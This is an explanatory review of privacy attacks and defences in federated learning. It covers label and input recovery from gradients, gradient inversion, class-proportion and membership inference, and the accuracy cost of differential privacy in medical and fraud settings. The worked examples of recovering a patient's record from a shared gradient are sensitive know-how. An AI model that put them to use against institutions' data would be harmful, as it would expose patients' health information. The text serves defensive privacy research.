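A classifier with several classes usually ends in a layer that gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant called the bias. The softmax function, used in the previous section to combine label sets, converts each score s_c into a probability p_c.

Let y_c be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the usual logarithmic loss with respect to s_c is then p_c − y_c. Raising a class's bias raises its score by the same amount, so the gradient for the biases is also p − y.

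Suppose the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first class is correct. The bias gradient is then

(0.2, 0.5, 0.3) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3).

Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gradient entry for the correct class is always negative and the others are positive. Anyone who sees the gradient can therefore identify the label from the signs.

With a batch of records, the gradient is an average. It no longer shows which record has which label, but it can still show how many records belong to each class. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, review several methods based on rearranging the formula:

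records in class c = batch size × (mean of p_c − bias gradient for c).

If a batch of 8 records has a mean prediction of (0.5, 0.5) and a bias gradient of (−0.25, 0.25), it contains 8 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 6 records of the first class and 8 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 2 of the second.

The server does not receive the mean prediction, but it can estimate it by running similar records through the model. It needs no estimate if the heart-disease logistic regression starts with all parameters at zero, because the model then gives every patient a 50% chance of disease. In that case, the first-round gradient for the constant is 0.5 minus the share of patients who are ill. A hospital that sends its full gradient in that round and reports −0.1 has disclosed that exactly 60% of its patients have heart disease.

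Local training makes the counts harder to recover, because the predictions change with every step and the update sums the gradients from all the steps. According to Zhu and colleagues, label inference has not worked well when clients make several passes over their records in batches of more than about 50.

### Recovering the inputs

The last layer's gradients also reveal its inputs. The gradient for a weight is (p − y) times the input that the weight multiplies, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label. The gradient for the bias is p − y alone, so dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the input. Logistic regression has only one layer, so its inputs are the patient's record.

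Patient 2 in the first section's fictitious table has heart disease. If the model predicts a 60% chance of disease, p − y is −0.4.

| | Age | Resting blood pressure | Cholesterol | Maximum heart rate | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 58 | 130 | 286 | 112 | 1 |
| Gradient | −23.2 | −52.0 | −114.4 | −44.8 | −0.4 |

Dividing each of the first four gradients by the last recovers the record exactly, and the last gradient is negative, which shows that the patient is ill. Hospitals usually rescale their inputs before training, but a server that has the scaling parameters can reverse this.

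The calculation fails if the batch contains a second patient. Suppose the model gives patient 1, who is 63 and healthy, a 30% chance of disease. The summed gradient for age is 0.3 × 63 − 0.4 × 58 = −4.3, and for the constant it is −0.1. Their ratio is 43, which is neither patient's age. With 46 patients, the server would have to work out several hundred values from 14 numbers, although each further round of full gradients would give it 14 more numbers about the same patients.

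Batches of one can also occur by accident. If the hospital with 46 records uses batches of five, each pass ends with a single patient left over. FedAvg adds this patient's gradient to the others before the hospital sends its update, but a hospital that sent a gradient after every batch would disclose the record.

In a neural network, the same division recovers the inputs to any layer in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a bias. If that layer comes first, its inputs are the original record. Image classifiers often have such a layer only at the end, where the division recovers features that earlier layers extracted from the image. To recover the image itself, an attacker usually has to search for it.

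### Searching for an image that fits the gradient

Gradient inversion, also called gradient matching, looks for an image that would have produced the gradient the server received.

1. The attacker starts with random noise, or with a typical image of the right kind.
2. The attacker computes the gradient that the model would produce for this image.
3. The attacker measures how far this gradient is from the received one.
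4. The attacker changes the pixels slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.

The search tries to find an image x that minimises d(∇ℓ(x), g), where g is the received gradient and d is a measure of distance. It can succeed only if images whose gradients are close to g also resemble the real image.

The first demonstrations that inputs can be recovered from shared gradients used small networks and single images. Phong and colleagues recovered inputs from shallow networks, and in 2019 a method called Deep Leakage from Gradients did the same for deeper ones. Geiping and colleagues then recovered much better images by comparing the directions of the gradients instead of the distance between them. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this history that shared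 gradients remain a considerable threat.

However, some of the early successes depended on information that a server might not have. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) pointed out that some leading attacks assumed knowledge of the private labels and the batch normalisation statistics. These statistics are the averages and spreads of the network's internal values for the client's images, so they greatly narrow the search. The attacks were much weaker without this information, but the study still advised against batches of fewer than 32 images.

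### Which networks leak images

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tests how well the attack works on modern networks. The server is honest-but-curious, so it does not change the model or the training procedure. Most tests otherwise give the server every advantage: one image per update, one local step and known labels.

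| Network | Images in the update | Normalisation | Recognisable image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 1 | usual for training | partly |
| Swin-T | 2 | usual for training | no |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | 1 | usual for training | no |
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | 16 | from the current batch | yes |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | 16 | from the current batch | no |
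| YOLOv8-nano, an object detector | 1 | from the current batch | no |
| YOLOv8-nano | 1 | fixed in advance | faintly |

The two ResNet-18 versions have the same depth and width, so a seemingly minor design choice determined whether the attack worked. The resistant version also became vulnerable when its normalisation used fixed statistics. Valadi and colleagues suggest that normalising with the current batch helps defend against the attack because the gradient then depends on the unknown image in a more complicated way than with fixed statistics. However, two other object detectors resisted the attack even with fixed statistics.

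A failed attack might only mean that the search was poor. To check this, Valadi and colleagues moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image. At each point they compared a step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. For the three object detectors in normal training, in 88% to 97% of cases at least one random step reduced the gradient mismatch more than the step towards the true image did. The mismatch would therefore have given an attacker starting from noise almost no guidance towards the true image. Two of the resistant classifiers did not have this problem, however, so their resistance must have another cause. Probably many different images fit their gradients about equally well.

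Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstructing images is improbable in modern, well-optimised configurations, even with one image per update. They tested each setting on a single image, but chose images that seemed vulnerable, which should have favoured the attacker. The conclusion is less reassuring for hospitals than for technology companies, because common medical-imaging projects use small networks and low-resolution images, which Valadi and colleagues say resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. They also leave open whether the results apply to tables of patient data.

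### Are medical images at greater risk?

There is good reason to think that medical images might leak more. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, note that medical images in one dataset look much alike, so their normalisation statistics are stable and reveal more. Medical projects also often start from a network already trained on other images, which makes the gradients more informative. On the other hand, most diagnoses have few classes, so a batch contains many images with the same label, which makes them harder to separate.

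The main experiment in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* suggests that what an attacker can recover depends more on the number of images than on whether they are medical. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) simulated nine clients that trained a classifier on chest X-rays, and repeated the experiment with photographs of the retina. Eight clients had between 8 and 512 training images and used batches of four or eight. The ninth had one image. The attacker received the normalisation statistics and started from the average of another public image collection.

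The attack recovered a recognisable image only from the client with one image. For the other clients, the reconstructions resembled the real images less than the attacker's starting image did. Late in training, the attack produced pictures that looked like real X-rays but matched no patient in the training data. An onlooker could easily mistake these for successful reconstructions.

Jiang and colleagues present gradient inversion as a severe threat to patients, but their work builds on this experiment. They use the same kinds of images and again include a client with one image as the hardest case to defend. The two views are closer than they appear, because the clearest evidence of danger comes from updates based on one image, which a hospital can easily avoid sending. The experiments do not establish a safe minimum number of images, because Hatamizadeh and colleagues had no client with between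 two and seven.

Local training offers further protection because, after many steps, the update is no longer the gradient of any single batch, so the attacker has to reproduce the whole sequence of steps. Zhu and colleagues ran nine published attacks in a simulated federation. In one test, 100 clients each had about 500 small photographs and trained on them in batches of ten, making one pass per round. The Deep Leakage from Gradients attack, which had worked on single images, produced unrecognisable pictures.

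### What the server may do and know

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no existing attack can effectively breach private data in realistic settings, although one attack in their experiments still recovered high-quality images after many local steps. That attack required the server to add layers to the model, which made the model noticeably worse. *Aegis* (2026), a proposed defence for medical federated learning, similarly distinguishes gradient matching, which degrades sharply with large batches and several local passes, from attacks that use specially prepared layers, which remain practical.

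The distinction between an honest and a dishonest server is not always clear. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026), institutions adapt a large image network by training only a small set of added parameters, which should leak less because the updates contain fewer numbers. But the server specifies a version of the network with extra parameters for the position of each image patch, and it already has an image generator trained on similar pictures. Compared with an earlier attack that also used a generator, the position parameters raised the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 decibels on CIFAR-10, cutting the squared pixel error to about a tenth.

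The main tests used one image and one local step, but the improvement persisted with larger batches and several steps. Badiya and colleagues also call their server honest-but-curious, because it chooses the network openly before training and then follows the protocol. Valadi and colleagues gave their attacker neither the choice of network nor a generator, so the two results are compatible. The difference between these attackers shows that "honest-but-curious" is too vague for a risk assessment. Hospitals can remove one of the two advantages by choosing the network themselves, but they can't prevent a server from obtaining public medical images.

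Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Breaking Secure Aggregation* that a dishonest server can also weaken secure aggregation.

### Learning an institution's class proportions

An institution may want to keep its class proportions secret even if no individual record leaks. *Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare organisation that works out how common a disease is, stockpiles the medicine and manipulates its price. Retailers could similarly learn which products a competitor sells most. For a bank, the share of payments labelled as fraud might show competitors how well its controls work.

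The bias gradient reveals these proportions directly in the simplest cases. After many local steps, the server can use a method based on simulation instead:

1. The server estimates how many records the institution has. It trains on collections of different sizes and compares the lengths of the resulting gradients with the institution's.
2. It creates many imaginary institutions of that size, each with different class proportions, using its own records of the same kind.
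3. It trains them alongside the real federation and records how accurately each one predicts each class after every round. Classes with few training records tend to do worse on new records.
4. It trains a second model to predict the class proportions from these accuracies, and applies it to the real institution's models.

Ma and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits, clothing, facial expressions and news articles, and found it more accurate than earlier methods. It still worked when the institutions added noise for differential privacy, as expected, because such noise usually hides the influence of one record, while class proportions depend on all of them.

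The server needs suitable records of its own, which are easier to find for news articles than for rare diseases. It also needs each institution's separate model, so with secure aggregation it could estimate only the combined proportions.

### What the finished model reveals

Protecting the messages does not change the finished model. Anyone who has the model can look for traces of its training records, whether the institutions trained it together or pooled their data.

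In property inference, an attacker tries to learn facts about the training data as a whole that the classifier was not designed to predict, such as the proportion of women among the patients. Zhu and colleagues credit Ganju and colleagues with showing that an attacker can infer such properties from a neural network's parameters. The attacker typically trains many models, some on data with the property and some on data without it, and then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their parameters. An attacker who has only the finished model can infer properties of the institutions' combined data, but not which institution is responsible for them.

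In a membership inference attack, someone who already has all or part of a person's record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Learning that it was may reveal little if the model was trained on the general population, but if the model was trained only on cancer patients, the attacker learns that the person has cancer.

The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they have trained on. The simplest version flags a record as a member if its loss is below a threshold. Better versions train comparison models with and without the record, then measure which group the target model's confidence on that record matches more closely.

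Several medical models have proved vulnerable to attack. *De-identification is not enough* attacked a classifier that assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes. The classifier was trained on 8,066 notes with identifying details removed, and the attack reached a ROC-AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, an attack on a deliberately overfitted model of cancer notes reached 0.71.

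The cancer project also trained a second model on public notes labelled by the first. The attack on this second model scored only 0.55, with a confidence interval that included chance. But in that test the second model had learned to give the same output for every note. A model that ignores its input can't leak membership, so the result does not show that a useful copy would be safe.

### How often the attacker would be right

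How far to trust a positive answer depends on the attack's false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags, which the ROC-AUC does not show. *BCFL-DAI-PUB*, a study of federated credit-risk models, uses membership advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and treats values above 0.10 as significant leakage.

The attack in that study flags every record whose loss is below the median of a reference population. If that population resembles the non-members, the attack will wrongly flag about half of them, so an advantage of 0.10 means finding 60% of members at a false-positive rate of 50%. If 10% of the records an attacker checks are members, only 12% of those flagged will be members, compared with 10% of records chosen at random.

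Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, make this argument in general form. If a share q of the candidates are members, the proportion of positive answers that are correct is

q × TPR / [q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. They require this proportion to be at least 95% when q is 10%. The attack must also work on an accurate model that has not overfitted, and at a reasonable cost. They find that no leading attack meets all their conditions, and conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice.

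Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measure the risk for each patient and reach a more worrying conclusion. For every dataset, they trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients, so that each record was in the training data for about half the models. A record's ROC-AUC is the probability that a model trained on it is more confident about it than a model that was not. The attack did little better than chance across all patients together, but it succeeded almost every time for some individuals.

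The true-positive rates below are calculated from a ROC-AUC, assuming that the model's confidence follows two equally wide bell curves, one for members and one for non-members.

| ROC-AUC | False-positive rate | Members found | Correct if 10% are members | Correct if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1% | 4% | 29% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 50% | 85% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 22% | 96% | 69% |

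At 0.65, the attacker would usually be wrong. At 0.95, a cautious attacker could meet the 95% requirement, but only for about a fifth of the members and only if 10% of candidates are members. An insurer that already knows someone attended one of the hospitals would start with better odds.

In a dermatology dataset, the proportion of patients with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 or more was zero for a small network, 1 in 10,000 for a larger one and 1 in 1,000 for a vision transformer that used images of 64 by 64 pixels. It was 1 in 10 for the same type of transformer with images of 128 by 128 pixels. Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to the models' capacity, but the two transformers have nearly the same number of parameters, so the more detailed images must also matter. The more exposed models were also better at diagnosis, so it is hard to avoid the risk by choosing a smaller model.

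These figures describe how much information the models contain, and an outsider might not be able to extract all of it. Knolle and colleagues therefore also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using a single comparison model and an ordinary computer. They reached ROC-AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals' collections, so the attack may partly have recognised the hospital. A real attacker could exploit the same difference, but the result is a poor measure of how well the attack would work among one hospital's patients.

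The attacker may not need the full record either. For some emergency patients, age, sex, main complaints and vital signs were enough for the attack to reach a high ROC-AUC. Patients from small groups also faced more risk. In the emergency data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, made up more than twice as large a share of the most exposed 1% of records as of the whole dataset. The patients of a small specialist hospital might also stand out in a federation, because few of the other hospitals' records resemble theirs.

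## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost?

Differential privacy defends against the attacks in the previous section by adding noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The loss of accuracy depends mostly on how many records each institution has. Banks with 200,000 payments each may be able to have a strict privacy guarantee and still gain a lot from training together, but for cities with about 110 patients each, even a loose guarantee can cancel the gain.

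### What the guarantee limits

The result of training should be almost as likely without any given patient as with them. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following definition. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) in S] + δ.

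With ε = 0.1, including a patient's record makes any result at most about 11% more likely. δ is a small allowance for results that exceed this limit, and should be less than one divided by the number of records. Some papers define ε for removing one record and others for replacing one, so their values are not exactly comparable.

The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows. Further computing on the result can't weaken the limit unless it uses the records again. Each new use of the records adds to the total privacy loss, which researchers describe as spending a privacy budget.

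The definition also limits membership inference. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest possible membership advantage as (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). The last column below ignores δ and assumes that 10% of the people an attacker checks are members.

| ε | Largest membership advantage | Most positive answers that can be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 23% |
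| 4 | 0.96 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.7% |

An attacker could meet Jebreel and colleagues' standard of 95% correct answers only if ε were above about 5.1. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks are usually much less accurate. Noise with an ε of 8 may therefore still protect patients in practice, but at that ε the definition of differential privacy alone guarantees very little.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

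The standard way to train a neural network under this definition is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each step of Abadi and colleagues' version works as follows.

1. Pick a random batch, including each record with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient for each record separately. If it is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up these clipped gradients, then add a random number to every entry of the sum. The random numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
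4. Divide by the expected batch size and take a step as usual.
5. Update a running total of the privacy spent.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the sum, and the noise hides a movement of that size. In the previous section, dividing patient 2's gradient, (−23.2, −52.0, −114.4, −44.8, −0.4), by its last entry recovered the patient's record. The gradient has length 135.4, so clipping with C = 1 scales it down to about (−0.17, −0.38, −0.84, −0.33, −0.003). Clipping alone does not protect the record, because the entries keep their proportions and the division still recovers it. With σ = 1, however, the noise in the last entry is typically over 300 times as large as the entry, so the division no longer recovers the record.

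The accounting in step 5 makes a large difference to the reported ε. Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps. The best general-purpose formula of the time gave ε = 9.34. Their own method, which uses the fact that the noise follows a bell curve, gave 1.26 for exactly the same training. Over T steps, the noise they need is of order

q √(T log(1/δ)) / ε,

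so four times as many steps require about twice the noise.

A seemingly simpler method is to train normally and add noise to the finished parameters, with the amount based on how far one record can move them. For a neural network, nobody has a tight limit on that distance, and Abadi and colleagues warn that noise sized for the worst case would make the model useless. Such limits exist for logistic regression, but even there, *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019) found in experiments that adding noise to the gradients instead gave much better accuracy.

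### One record or a whole institution

In federated training, each institution can run DP-SGD on its own records, so the privacy guarantee covers a single record. The alternative is to clip each institution's whole update and add noise to the average, which extends the guarantee to everything the institution contributed. Researchers usually use this second method when the participants are phones, but *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) also applies it to banks and hospitals.

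*On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) argues that hiding whether an institution took part is the wrong choice. Privacy law protects patients and customers rather than hospitals and banks, and it may even require an institution to disclose that it takes part. Hiding an institution also takes a lot of noise, which lowers accuracy. Training across phones needs less noise when participants are chosen at random in each round, but institutions typically take part in every round.

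The main loss of accuracy comes from having so few institutions. Suppose ten of them want to know what share of their patients have a disease. Each holds 1,000 records, marked 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the others. Changing one record moves the average of n records by at most 1/n. If δ is 0.00001, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10/n to that average gives an ε of about 0.5.

| Calculation | Noise | Ordinary sampling error |
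|---|---|---|
| One institution alone | 10/1,000 = 0.01 | 0.016 |
| Average of ten noisy answers | 0.01/√10 = 0.0032 | 0.005 |
| Noise added once to the pooled sum | 10/10,000 = 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Noise that hides a whole institution | 10/10 = 1 | 0.005 |

The sampling error assumes that about half the patients are ill. Protecting single records reduces accuracy only slightly here, since even in the second row the noise is smaller than the error the institutions would have anyway. But one institution can move the average by up to a tenth, so hiding its contribution takes noise as large as the whole range from 0 to 1. With a million phones, the same calculation would give noise of 0.00001.

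### Who adds the noise

In the second row, each institution adds its own noise before sending anything, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else. The method in the third row is about three times as accurate, but someone has to add up the exact totals before adding the noise. The institutions could trust a server to do this. Otherwise they need cryptography. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2019) proposes adding the noise to the combined gradients inside a secure multi-party computation, so that nobody sees the exact sum.

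With secure aggregation, each institution can instead add noise with a standard deviation of 10/√10, or about 3.2, to its total before masking it. Because the variances add, the noise in the combined sum has a standard deviation of 10, as the third row requires. But each institution relies on the others' noise. If the other nine colluded, they could subtract their own contributions, leaving the tenth protected only by its own noise. Its patients' ε would then be about three times as large as promised.

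### Adding noise to finished classifiers

Pathak, Rane and Raj (2010), in *Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers*, were early to apply the third row's approach to classifiers. Each party trains its own logistic regression, and a cryptographic protocol averages the parameters and adds noise once. The noise has a scale of

2/(n_min ε λ),

where n_min is the number of records in the smallest dataset and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights.

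Anyone who knew the noise could subtract it, so the protocol has to hide it from everyone. The parties and an untrusted coordinator find the smallest dataset without learning whose it is. Every party then draws noise scaled to its own number of records, and an encrypted calculation keeps only the noise from the party with the smallest dataset. Each participant ends up with a random share, and the shares add up to the noisy average.

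Pathak and colleagues tested this on 32,561 census records with 123 inputs, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When they split the records among five parties, the error was lowest with an even split of about 6,512 records each, and higher when the smallest party had 4,884 or 3,256. A noisy classifier trained on the pooled records had a lower error than all three.

Some of that gap was avoidable. One record can change its own party's parameters by at most 2/(nλ), but it changes the average of five sets of parameters by only a fifth as much. The parties could therefore have used a fifth of the noise. If the records were split equally, that is the amount the pooled classifier needs. The noise would still depend on the size of the smallest dataset. For the heart-disease hospitals, the one with 46 patients would determine the noise for all 740.

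### Voting on public data

Averaging parameters works only if all the classifiers have the same form. Hamm, Cao and Belkin (2016), in *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data*, let each party use any kind of classifier and combine the classifiers' predictions instead of their parameters. A trusted collector gathers the local classifiers and uses their votes to label public records. It then trains a new classifier on those records and adds noise to the new classifier's parameters before releasing it. The privacy guarantee covers all of a party's records at once.

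Majority voting is a poor way to produce the labels. If the other parties are evenly split on every public record, one party could reverse every label in the training set by reversing its votes. This is very unlikely, but differential privacy has to cover the worst case, so the noise has to be of order 1/ε however many parties take part. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance from that point, so the noise adds an error of order 1/ε².

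Hamm and colleagues therefore use soft votes. If a share α of the M parties votes positive on a public record, its loss becomes

α × (loss if positive) + (1 − α) × (loss if negative).

One party can change α by at most 1/M, even when the vote is tied, so the noise shrinks by a factor of M and the error it adds falls to order 1/(M²ε²).

In their activity-recognition test, 1,000 simulated users had six records each. Training on the pooled records gave an accuracy of about 90%, and training on one user's records alone gave about 47%. Without noise, majority voting reached 79% and soft votes 76%. Once noise was added, majority voting was already useless at ε = 10, while soft votes still beat training alone down to about ε = 1.

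The error depends on the number of participants, M, times ε. Ten hospitals would therefore need an ε of 100 for the noise to add as little error as it did with 1,000 users at ε = 1.

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) also trains a final model on labels chosen by a vote among separate classifiers, but it adds noise to the vote counts for each public record and releases only the winning label. Each label uses some of the privacy budget, so PATE labels few records and uses an analysis that counts less privacy loss when the classifiers agree by a wide margin. It therefore works best with many classifiers. With ten hospitals, the margin is at most ten votes, and noise that hides one vote may easily change the winner.

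### A separate budget for each institution

Liu and colleagues were the first to study closely what happens when each institution sets its own record-level privacy budget. Institution k runs DP-SGD with its own ε_k and δ_k and sends out only noisy updates. Others had used similar definitions but had not examined how the noise interacts with differences between institutions.

Taking part in the federation then causes no extra privacy loss. The loss occurs when an institution uses its records, which it would also do if it trained alone. The server's computations on the noisy updates add no further loss because those updates are already private. The institution also doesn't have to trust the server.

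Federation even reduces the harm from the noise, since independent noise partly cancels in the average. On a dataset of passing vehicles, local training beat FedAvg without privacy, but FedAvg could beat local training when both had the same privacy budget. Liu and colleagues explain this with a model of estimating averages. If s² is the variance of one institution's estimate, including the noise, and τ² is the variance of the true averages across K institutions, then the expected squared errors are

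s² for local training, and s²/K + (1 − 1/K) τ² for the shared average.

The shared average is better exactly when s² is larger than τ². More noise increases s² but leaves τ² unchanged.

Liu and colleagues recommend a compromise between the two, called mean-regularised multi-task learning (MR-MTL). Like FedMAP, it gives each institution its own model w_k. The penalty for differing from the average w̄ is (λ/2)‖w_k − w̄‖². The best λ in the simple model is s²/τ², so institutions should rely on each other more when the noise is stronger. The table gives the typical errors for the ten institutions above if their true disease rates have a standard deviation of 0.03. The second row uses noise of 50/n, or an ε of about 0.1.

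| | Local | Shared average | MR-MTL with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Noise of 0.05 per institution | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.030 |

The experiments with real classifiers followed this pattern. On vehicle data from 23 road sensors, with 872 to 1,933 training records each, MR-MTL clearly outperformed both local training and FedAvg at an ε of about 0.5. On activity data from 38 people wearing Google Glass, with 699 to 776 records each, it did so at an ε of about 1.5. MR-MTL also did well on CIFAR-10 photographs split unevenly among 30 participants, with 1,515 to 1,839 each. At very strict privacy budgets, plain FedAvg could do better, because MR-MTL then needs a large penalty, which can overwhelm the gradient.

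Other ways to adapt a shared model to each institution work less well under privacy. An institution that fine-tunes the FedAvg model on its own records has to add noise again, and no other institution's noise cancels it. Clustering methods such as IFCA use the records to choose a cluster, which uses up privacy budget that could have gone to training.

Choosing λ for MR-MTL also adds to the privacy loss. Training with several values and keeping the best uses the records each time, and in the worst case ten attempts multiply ε by ten. Choosing the number of attempts at random makes ε grow much more slowly. Even so, when Liu and colleagues accounted for an average of ten attempts in their simple model, the effect sometimes outweighed MR-MTL's advantage over local training and FedAvg. Their experiments with real classifiers did not count the privacy loss from tuning, so MR-MTL's advantage would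 probably be smaller in practice.

### Fraud detection with 200,000 records per bank

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated five banks, each with 200,000 synthetic payments, of which 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent. They report the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent with the share of fraud that the model catches.

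| Training | ε | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | no noise | 0.920 |
| FedAvg | 50 | 0.889 |
| FedAvg | 10 | 0.879 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 0.791 |
| Each bank alone | no noise | 0.643 |

Even at ε = 1, the federated model was much better than a model a bank trained alone without privacy protection. However, Roth and colleagues gave each bank only some of the types of fraud to train on and tested it on all of them. The types of fraud that real banks see overlap more, so local training should do better in practice. The fraud also followed simple rules, which may have made it easier to detect despite the noise. And the privacy guarantee covers only a single payment, not a customer's whole purchase history.

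### HIV risk with 110 records per city

Rahman and colleagues used real survey data from men who have sex with men in 13 European cities. They treated each city as an institution and trained a small neural network to predict HIV status from questionnaire answers. The federated models were trained on 1,427 records, including 248 from men with HIV. The table gives ε for the city with the weakest privacy guarantee.

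| Training | ε | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Each city alone | no noise | 0.565 |
| FedProx | no noise | 0.628 |
| FedProx with DP-SGD | 93 | 0.650 |
| FedProx with DP-SGD | 22 | 0.629 |
| FedProx with DP-SGD | 8 | 0.553 |
| FedProx with DP-SGD | 4 | 0.524 |
| FedProx with DP-SGD | 1 | 0.523 |

The gain at ε = 93 came from clipping rather than privacy, since clipping without any noise gave 0.651. At ε = 8, the benefit of federation had disappeared, and at ε = 4 the model was close to guessing. Rahman and colleagues conclude that they could not get both useful accuracy and a meaningful privacy guarantee on their data.

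The values of ε were high because the cities had few records. With the noise multiplier σ fixed at 0.8, a city with 59 records had an ε of 92.9. The same training would give an ε of 20.4 with 1,000 records and 5.2 with 10,000. In the smallest city, each step used about half of the men, so every record influenced the model many times. In a city with 10,000 records, each record would be used in about one step in 313.

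Reaching ε = 8 for the smallest city required raising σ to about 4.4. Each of the network's 9,857 parameters receives its own noise, so the noise vector in a single step was about 437 times the clipping length. The gradients of some 30 men could add up to at most 30 times the clipping length. Averaging over steps and cities removes part of the noise, but evidently not enough. Using a smaller model made little difference at σ = 2, where a logistic regression with 52 parameters scored 0.631 and the network scored 0.629.

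Tuning affected accuracy as much as noise did. With the learning rate that Rahman and colleagues first used, the private models scored about 0.53 even at ε = 93, and so did models with clipping but no noise. A better learning rate raised both to 0.65. Poor results attributed to privacy in earlier studies may also have come from a poorly chosen learning rate. The ε values in the table cover only one training run, not the search for the learning rate, so the total privacy loss was higher.

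### When a large ε passes for protection

Good accuracy under differential privacy means little unless ε is small. Hoang (2025), in *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Adjusting the noise during training gave up to 80.4% accuracy with two institutions, 5 to 7 percentage points more than constant noise. But the training runs Hoang compares started from ε values between 100 and 2,000. At ε = 100, the definition allows one patient's scan to make a result up to e^100 times more likely, a number with 44 digits, so it rules out practically nothing.

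The noise may still have had an effect. Rahman and colleagues ran a simple membership attack on their own models. It scored a ROC-AUC of 0.559 against a model trained without noise and 0.485, no better than chance, against the one with ε = 93. But they point out that the attack was weak, and a stronger one might have succeeded. A project that uses a large ε has to rely on the results of the attacks it has tried as evidence of privacy. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's official guidance for judging such claims.

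Small differences in accuracy also deserve caution. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* reports single training runs on one artificially divided dataset, and warns that differences of one or two points between methods may be due to chance. DP-SGD adds randomness to the usual variation between runs.

### Rare classes and small institutions

Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for rare classes, partly because it is designed to limit each record's influence, which also limits the combined influence of a few records. With δ = 0, removing all k records of a rare disease changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(kε). For four patients and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.5, so the model has to be nearly the same whether or not the hospital's records include the disease.

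At the fraud rates in Roth and colleagues' data, a batch of 200 payments contains about one fraudulent payment. DP-SGD clips that payment's gradient to a length of at most C, then adds noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate of the batch's summed gradient. The gradients of the 199 legitimate payments can add up, but the fraudulent payment's gradient has no similar gradient to add to until later batches. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases.

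Overall accuracy can hide this damage. A fraud detector that never flags anything is right about 99.5% of the time. *CB-GFL*, a federated method for healthcare, therefore plans to report how well its models detect heart disease at each privacy budget, as well as their accuracy.

In the HIV study, the share of men with HIV, the rare class, that the model identified varied widely between runs that differed only in their random numbers. Across five runs, it ranged from 12% to 73% at ε = 8 and from 8% to 92% at ε = 4. With weaker noise (σ between 0.5 and 1.2), the range was at most 15 percentage points. A clinic that trained the model once could not tell from ε alone whether it had one of the better models or one of the worse ones.

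It is less clear whether privacy also makes accuracy more unequal between institutions. Rahman and colleagues compared the cities with noise, at ε = 93, and without it, and found differences too small to separate from chance. Some cities had fewer than ten men with HIV in the test data. But small institutions do need more noise to reach the same ε. When Rahman and colleagues regrouped the same 1,427 men into two large institutions, the worst ε fell from 92.9 to 25.5 with no change in σ. Hospitals that already share a legal owner or a records department might therefore gain more privacy by training as one institution than by choosing a better algorithm.

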